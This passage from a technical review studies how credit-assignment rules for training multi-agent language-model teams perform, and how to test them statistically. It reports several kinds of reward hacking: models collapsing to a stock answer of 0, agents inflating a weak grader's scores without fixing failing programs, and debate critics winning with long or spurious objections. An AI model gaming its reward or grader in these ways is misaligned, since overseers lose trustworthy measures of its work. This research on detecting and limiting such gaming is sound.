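Training for too long creates this kind of shared error. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. On a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, their model at first improved as fast as one trained on true labels, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed into giving a stock answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that correctly calculated the mass of sucrose in a chemistry problem, 68.4 grams, but then gave 0 as its final answer,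 as it did for an unrelated physics problem. Every sample gave 0, so each earned full reward.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) could delay the collapse by tuning the training but not prevent it, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. However, runs with only 32 or 128 training questions stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour. They also find that majority rewards work when the model's initial confidence matches its correctness, because training makes already likely answers more likely.

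MACA avoids the stock-answer incentive in each round of training by fixing the labels beforehand, so an agent can't make 0 the label by answering 0. However, the labels become outdated as the model trains. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced much less of the update that true labels would have produced. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of questions with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on that set peaks.

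### A model as the grader

A grader can tell a group that its majority is wrong, which a majority label never can. Its own errors then enter the credit. Write the grade g as true correctness c plus an error e. The group term becomes

$$g - g_{-i} = (c - c_{-i}) + (e - e_{-i}),$$

where the subscript −i marks the result without agent i. An error that inflates both grades equally cancels out, but an error that the agent itself causes does not. The example below uses invented grades for a group's program.

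| What the agent's message does | Grade with it | Grade without it | Shared reward | Group term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in a group whose failing program already looks good | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Fixes the program | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.73 | +0.12 |
| Makes a failing program look better | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 | +0.19 |

The group term removes the unearned 0.80 in the top row. It also rewards the agent more for making the program look better than for fixing it. A local term based on grades has the same weakness, since an agent can raise the grade of its own answer without correcting it.

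*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* (2026), a Stanford course project by Andrew Park (not the Park of MAPoRL), tested how credit rules perform under a weak grader. Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents that discussed a programming problem and submitted one program, without a vote. A Llama-3.2-3B model read the discussion and the program and gave a grade between 0 and 1. It had no access to the tests that determined whether the program worked. Park ran those tests separately and did not use the results in the reward.

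Each team trained under one of three reward rules: every agent received the team's grade, each agent received the grader's score for its own contribution, or each agent received the change it caused in the team's grade. To measure that change, Park resampled one agent's contribution, held the others' fixed and had the grader score the result. The table gives averages over five seeds on 50 held-out problems after 240 training steps, with standard errors for the gap.

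| Credit | Grade | True pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no team | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Individual grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Change in the team's grade | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Teams credited for changes in the grade earned the lowest grades of the three and solved the most problems. Their smaller gap between grade and true pass rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Their lead over teams given the shared reward is less certain, because it is five problems out of 50, or about 1.5 standard errors.

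The grader's errors were mostly grades that were too high for failing programs. It gave a failing program at least 0.5 in 40.5% of all held-out evaluations, and a working program less than 0.5 in 1.3%. Failing programs averaged 0.61 and working ones 0.73, so repairing a program raised its grade only slightly. In its written reasons, the grader praised process and presentation.

### Why marginal credit need not resist inflated grades

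Park argues that rewarding each agent for how it changes the grade ties its reward to its real effect. Errors common to the grades being compared cancel out, which supports this explanation, but the theory of baselines doesn't support it. When an agent's last message is resampled, the resulting grade is a baseline, so the expected update still points towards a higher grade, as it does under a shared reward. If presentation raises the grade, agents should eventually learn to use it under either rule.

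Another explanation is that this rule trained the agents less. In Park's description, the rule multiplies the team's shared advantage by each agent's credit instead of replacing the advantage with the credit. The team's grade is usually well above zero, but the change one agent causes is often close to zero, so this rule's updates would be smaller unless the optimizer rescales them. The product can also have the wrong sign. If an agent lowers the grade in an attempt that scored below average, its credit and the team's advantage are both negative, so their product is positive and the update makes the harmful message more likely.

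Park reports held-out results at steps 120 and 240 but none for the untrained team. The high pass rate under marginal credit could therefore mean that training improved the agents, or that it harmed them less than training under the other rules did. On the training problems, true pass rates rose by 0.13 under marginal credit and 0.15 under the shared reward, so the agents learned something under both. On the held-out problems, accuracy stayed flat or fell between the two checkpoints under every rule.

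These results come from one pair of models on short programming problems. A better grader would leave less to exploit, while more capable agents might find ways to raise the grade that these agents missed. The 0.03 gap is a reason to test marginal credit under a weak grader, but relying on it should wait until someone repeats the comparison with other pairs.

### Rewarding a critic for finding errors

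Another remedy keeps the credit rule but gives the grader more information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used adversarial debate instead of deliberation. One model from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved a competition-style mathematics problem as the generator, then argued against the solution as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the final answer was right. The generator earned r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − r. The study used true answers only to measure the results.

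Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. The two-point gain is modest, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, since a trainer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. Some of that stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the generator.

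The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will end with the players exploiting the judge unless the trainer restricts them. They describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the generator's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge, a critic alone gave less protection, and letting the generator reply restored part of it.

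Whether a critic helps also depends on both the critic and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studied debate without training, found that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Such checking is relatively easy in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect where no objective answer exists.

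A trainer could combine the two remedies by having a critic challenge the group decision before the judge grades it, then computing the group term from the judge's verdicts. Each different decision that results from removing an agent would need its own critique and verdict. The critic would have to be equally harsh on all of these decisions, because a harsher critique of one would change the agent's credit even if the decisions with and without that agent were equally good.

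## Testing whether the reward did its job

A higher score after training doesn't show that the two-part reward caused the improvement, whether the grade comes from an answer key or a model. Almost any training gives agents practice, and some credit rules also use extra computation. To find out what the reward contributed, a researcher has to train otherwise identical groups on different rewards and compare them.

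### Four groups, four rewards

The test needs four arms, trained on a shared reward, the local term only, the group term only, and both terms. All four start from the same models and use the same optimizer, prompts and questions. They also get the same total computation, including responses the trainer generates only to work out each agent's credit. If re-running a discussion without each agent in turn raises the number of responses per discussion from 9 to 21, the shared-reward arm should get 2.3 times as many discussions as an arm that needs those re-runs. The researcher trains every arm several times with different random seeds and writes down the predictions before seeing any results.

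| Comparison | What changes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group term only against shared reward | the number subtracted from the reward | faster learning, especially in large groups, towards the same accuracy |
| Local term only against shared reward | agents earn reward for their own answers instead of the group's | higher individual accuracy, but errors that coincide more |
| Both terms against local term only | adds the group term | less copying, if agents start out independent |
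| Both terms against group term only | adds the local term | faster learning when peers usually agree |
| Both terms against shared reward | the whole package | higher group accuracy |

The top row applies only if the baseline is sound. Vote deletion is not a sound baseline for messages that other agents later read, so if the trainer uses it for those messages, a difference between the arms could come from that error.

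A fifth arm that adds the local term to a shared reward would be worth running. It differs from the two-part reward only because it omits the leave-one-out comparison. If it performs just as well, trainers can keep the local term and stop computing what the group would have done without each agent.

Each arm should have its learning rate tuned separately, because the rewards differ in size and noise. In the nine-agent test by Ben-Gal and Tong, leave-one-out scored 2 points higher than the shared reward at one learning rate and 20 points higher at twice that rate. Each arm should get the same number of tuning trials, on questions that the final test doesn't use.

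Zhang proposes a similar standard for all credit assignment research, a card that researchers fill in for each study. Zhang asks for a test that changes only the credit rule and keeps the model, data, optimizer and number of sampled runs the same. A claim fails if the effect has the wrong sign or is smaller than a threshold set in advance. Researchers are also asked to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices of comparison. For deliberation, that means repeating the analysis with both vote deletion and re-runs.

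### What to measure besides group accuracy

Two groups can reach the same accuracy in different ways. On yes-or-no questions, three agents that are each right 70% of the time, independently, reach 78.4% by majority vote. A group whose three agents always give the same answer matches this if that answer is right 78.4% of the time. Its individual scores are higher, but two of its agents are unnecessary.

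| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First-round and final accuracy of each agent | first-round accuracy rises, but the gain from discussion doesn't | agents solve problems better but don't deliberate better |
| | first-round accuracy falls while final accuracy holds | agents leave the work to their peers |
| Rates of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes | both fall together | agents have stopped revising |
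| | repairs happen almost only when most peers are right | agents copy the majority |
| Share of pivotal votes | falls further than the rise in accuracy explains | redundant agents or herding |
| Correlation of errors | rises between the first round and the last, with no gain for the group | herding |
| Accuracy with strangers as teammates | far below accuracy with training partners | agents rely on their partners' habits |
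| Accuracy of one model with the same computation | equals the group's | discussion isn't worth its cost |

Each rate of change should be a share of the answers that could have changed in that direction. An agent that is right 80% of the time has few wrong answers left to fix, so a raw count of corrections would fall even if the agent had become better at making them.

The share of pivotal votes also needs a reference point. If three agents have the same accuracy p on yes-or-no questions and their errors have a correlation of ρ, each agent's vote is pivotal with probability

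$$2p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

If two agents answer independently and each improves from 70% to 80% accuracy, the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right falls from 42% to 32% without any herding. A fall to 20% at the same final accuracy would imply a correlation of about 0.38 between their errors. Hard questions cause some of this correlation, because every agent tends to miss them. The first-round answers show how correlated the errors were before the agents read one another's answers.

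A large gain from discussion doesn't prove that training produced it. Pulici and colleagues note that accuracy fell by 5.2 points when their trained agents worked without debate, and interpret this as a sign of specialized roles. The accuracy of DeepScaleR, which wasn't trained for debate, fell by 5.0 points in the same comparison.

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, used a more informative check on groups whose agents each held some of the facts. When they gave a single agent all the facts, its accuracy was 92.7% before training and 92.6% after. On problems that a single agent with all the facts could solve both before and after training, the group's accuracy rose by 17.7 points, so the agents had become better at pooling facts.

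The same paper expands the comparison with a single model into three increasingly hard baselines for the group to beat: the accuracy of one agent, the accuracy of a majority vote among n independent agents, and the chance that at least one of the n is right. Here n is the number of independent agents that could run on the group's token budget, which is the group's token use divided by one agent's. No rule for choosing among the n answers can exceed the third baseline.

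On GPQA-Diamond, four agents that debated for two rounds were right 89.9% of the time, which wasn't clearly better than a single agent. The debate used as many tokens as 4.2 independent agents, at least one of which would have been right 94.8% of the time. When each agent held different facts, groups that simply forwarded those facts scored 31 points above the rate at which at least one independent agent was right. A group that only selects well among its first answers can't exceed that rate. Deliberating agents usually all see the same question, so a vote among independent agents is a fairer baseline for them.

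The single model should also get the same training. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B agent alone, and it reached 75.2% on MATH500. A Thinker and Solver trained with a shared reward reached 75.4%, but the pair wrote two responses per question instead of one.

### How many questions

The LogiQA voting experiment, where leave-one-out led the shared reward by ten questions, shows how little a small difference can mean. For an accuracy p on n questions, here about 44% on 651, the standard error is

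$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{651}} = 0.019,$$

or about 1.9 points. The difference between two such scores, if they came from separate sets of questions, would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The observed difference of 1.54 points is just over half of that, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to +7 points.

Both groups answered the same questions, however, so a paired comparison is possible. Questions that both groups get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. If D is the share of questions that exactly one group gets right, detecting a true difference of δ takes about

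$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{D - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. The two constants set the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table gives the result for a difference of 1.5 points.

| Design | Questions only one group gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each group | – | 17,200 per group |
| Same questions | 30% | 10,500 |
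| Same questions | 20% | 7,000 |
| Same questions | 10% | 3,500 |

LogiQA's test set is too small under any of these assumptions. With D at 20%, a test with 651 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Li and colleagues don't report D. If it was 20%, the two groups disagreed on 130 questions, with leave-one-out right on 70 and the other group right on 60. Chance could easily produce that split. In an exact test, a ten-question lead would be significant only if the groups had disagreed on 20 questions or fewer, which is very unlikely for groups trained separately.

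### How many training runs

A larger test set makes the estimate for two particular groups more precise, but training again with another random seed would produce different groups. If scores from repeated runs of one arm have a standard deviation of σ, detecting a difference of δ takes about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each arm. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 7 runs of each arm if σ is 1 point, 16 if it is 1.5 and 28 if it is 2.

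Real variation can be far larger. Ben-Gal and Tong compared two contribution signals in three-agent teams over seven paired runs, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −6.3 to +6.0 points. With that much variation, detecting a 1.5-point difference would take well over 100 runs. One agent collapsed during training, which probably widened the interval, but a test can't leave out such runs because collapses are part of a reward's effect.

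Each seed has to repeat the training as well as the answering. Pulici and colleagues report ten seeds for every model, including published models they didn't train, so the seeds seem to measure only variation in the answers. Their counterfactual advantage scored 0.8 points higher than ordinary GRPO, with an interval from −0.2 to +1.8. About 25 such seeds would be enough to detect a gap of that size reliably, but the result would show only that one trained set of critics beat another.

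Pairing runs also helps, and the researcher can do this by giving all four arms the same initial weights and the same order of questions. Ben-Gal and Tong's design, which trains copies of an agent on different signals inside one team, doesn't work for deliberating agents. The copies would read one another's answers, so an improvement from one reward would help agents trained on another. Whether an agent herds also depends on how its peers behave, so the researcher has to train a separate group on each reward.

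Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons. If each had a 5% risk of a false alarm and all six were independent, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 26%. The comparisons share arms, so the true risk is somewhat lower. A researcher can name one main comparison in advance or set a stricter standard for all six, though the stricter standard takes about 54% more questions or runs.

Committing to predictions beforehand also prevents selective reporting. In Ben-Gal and Tong's work, nine of eleven predictions about gradient noise held, but all four about training three-agent teams failed. Reporting only the noise measurements would have made the method look much more useful.

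Cost doesn't explain why the four-arm test is missing. Ben-Gal and Tong's nine-agent teams cost about $2.60 each, so 16 runs of each arm would cost about $170 at that price. Discussion, re-runs and larger models would raise the total several times over, but it would still be small for a research project.

### How close existing experiments come

As of early December 2026, no study on arXiv appears to have run all four arms on deliberating agents. Andrew Park's course project on weak graders came close, but none of its arms combined an agent's own grade with the change that agent caused in the team's grade, and its rewards came from an unreliable grader instead of an answer key.

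He, Cai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with reliable grades. Groups of four small Qwen agents searched software documentation for planted contradictions and shared a message board. The group submitted every contradiction any agent claimed, without a vote. Its score was F1, which combines precision (the share of claims that are right) with recall (the share of planted contradictions found). The table shows percentages after 40 training steps.

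| Reward | F1, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, eight agents | Precision, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5 | 33.3 | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| Own success | 7.7 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Shared reward | 10.9 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Shapley value with a share of the group's score | 15.9 | 58.4 | 20.1 | 49.7 |

An agent trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 working alone, but groups of such agents did worse than groups of untrained agents. According to the paper, this happens because a claim raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. An agent that scores 6% alone therefore gains from a guess with a 4% chance of being right, while a group that scores 20% loses from any guess with less than a 10% chance.

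The four-arm test would look for this conflict between individual and group reward, but the conflict should matter less in a vote, because each voter gives only one answer and a wrong answer does harm only if it changes the result. The Shapley arm also passed some credit to agents whose messages others had cited, so the Shapley value alone may not explain its lead. With eight agents, that arm beat the untrained group by only 0.6 points.

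*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a shared reward with credit for individual messages. Agents discussed which of four options had the highest total rating, and each saw only some of the ratings. A program calculated the probability each agent should assign to the right option, given what it had read. A message that raised that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners was worth two bits, one for each. Agents also earned reward for choosing well and adding up the ratings correctly in private.

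Across seven unfamiliar tasks, models trained this way averaged about 3 points more than models trained on the team's result alone, for all three base models. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewarding messages from the effect of rewarding private answers. The trained agents also disclosed more private facts and ignored their teammates less often than untrained agents, but the published behaviour figures don't include agents trained on the team's result alone, so we can't tell whether a shared reward would have changed behaviour just as much.

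The table lists the main experiments. "Partly" means that something besides the credit rule also changed.

| Experiment | Setting | Credit rule | Compared with | Matched computation | Credit rule isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Thomason | three agents, discussion and vote | local term plus group term | debate and other systems | no | no |
| Li and colleagues, LogiQA | three voters, no discussion | vote deletion | shared reward | nearly | yes, but no repeat runs reported |
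| Li and colleagues, mathematics | Thinker, then Solver | removal of the Thinker | shared reward | no | partly |
| Ben-Gal and Tong | nine agents and a router, no discussion | leave-one-out estimate | shared reward in the same team | yes | yes |
| C3 | Reasoner, then Actor | message replacement | shared reward | no, C3 used less | partly |
| Pulici and colleagues | critics read others' answers, no vote | generators' accuracy as baseline | ordinary GRPO | same amount of data | partly |
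| SHARP | planner and workers | shared reward plus leave-one-out | shared reward | no | partly |
| ReMA with influence reward | planner and reasoner take turns | effect on the next message | same method without it | nearly | yes, but no error margins |
| Andrew Park | three agents discuss one program | change in a weak grader's grade | team's grade, own grade | no | partly |
| He, Cai and colleagues | agents share a message board | Shapley value with a share of the group's score | own success, shared reward | same number of steps | partly |
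| Chen, Lin and colleagues | discussion with split facts | value of messages plus private answers | team's result | same procedure | partly |

The nine-agent test was the only one that both gave the compared methods equal computation and isolated the effect of the credit rule over repeated training runs. However, its agents never read one another's answers. Only one experiment used the full two-part reward in a discussion with a vote, and it neither equalized computation nor isolated the credit rule's effect over repeated runs.
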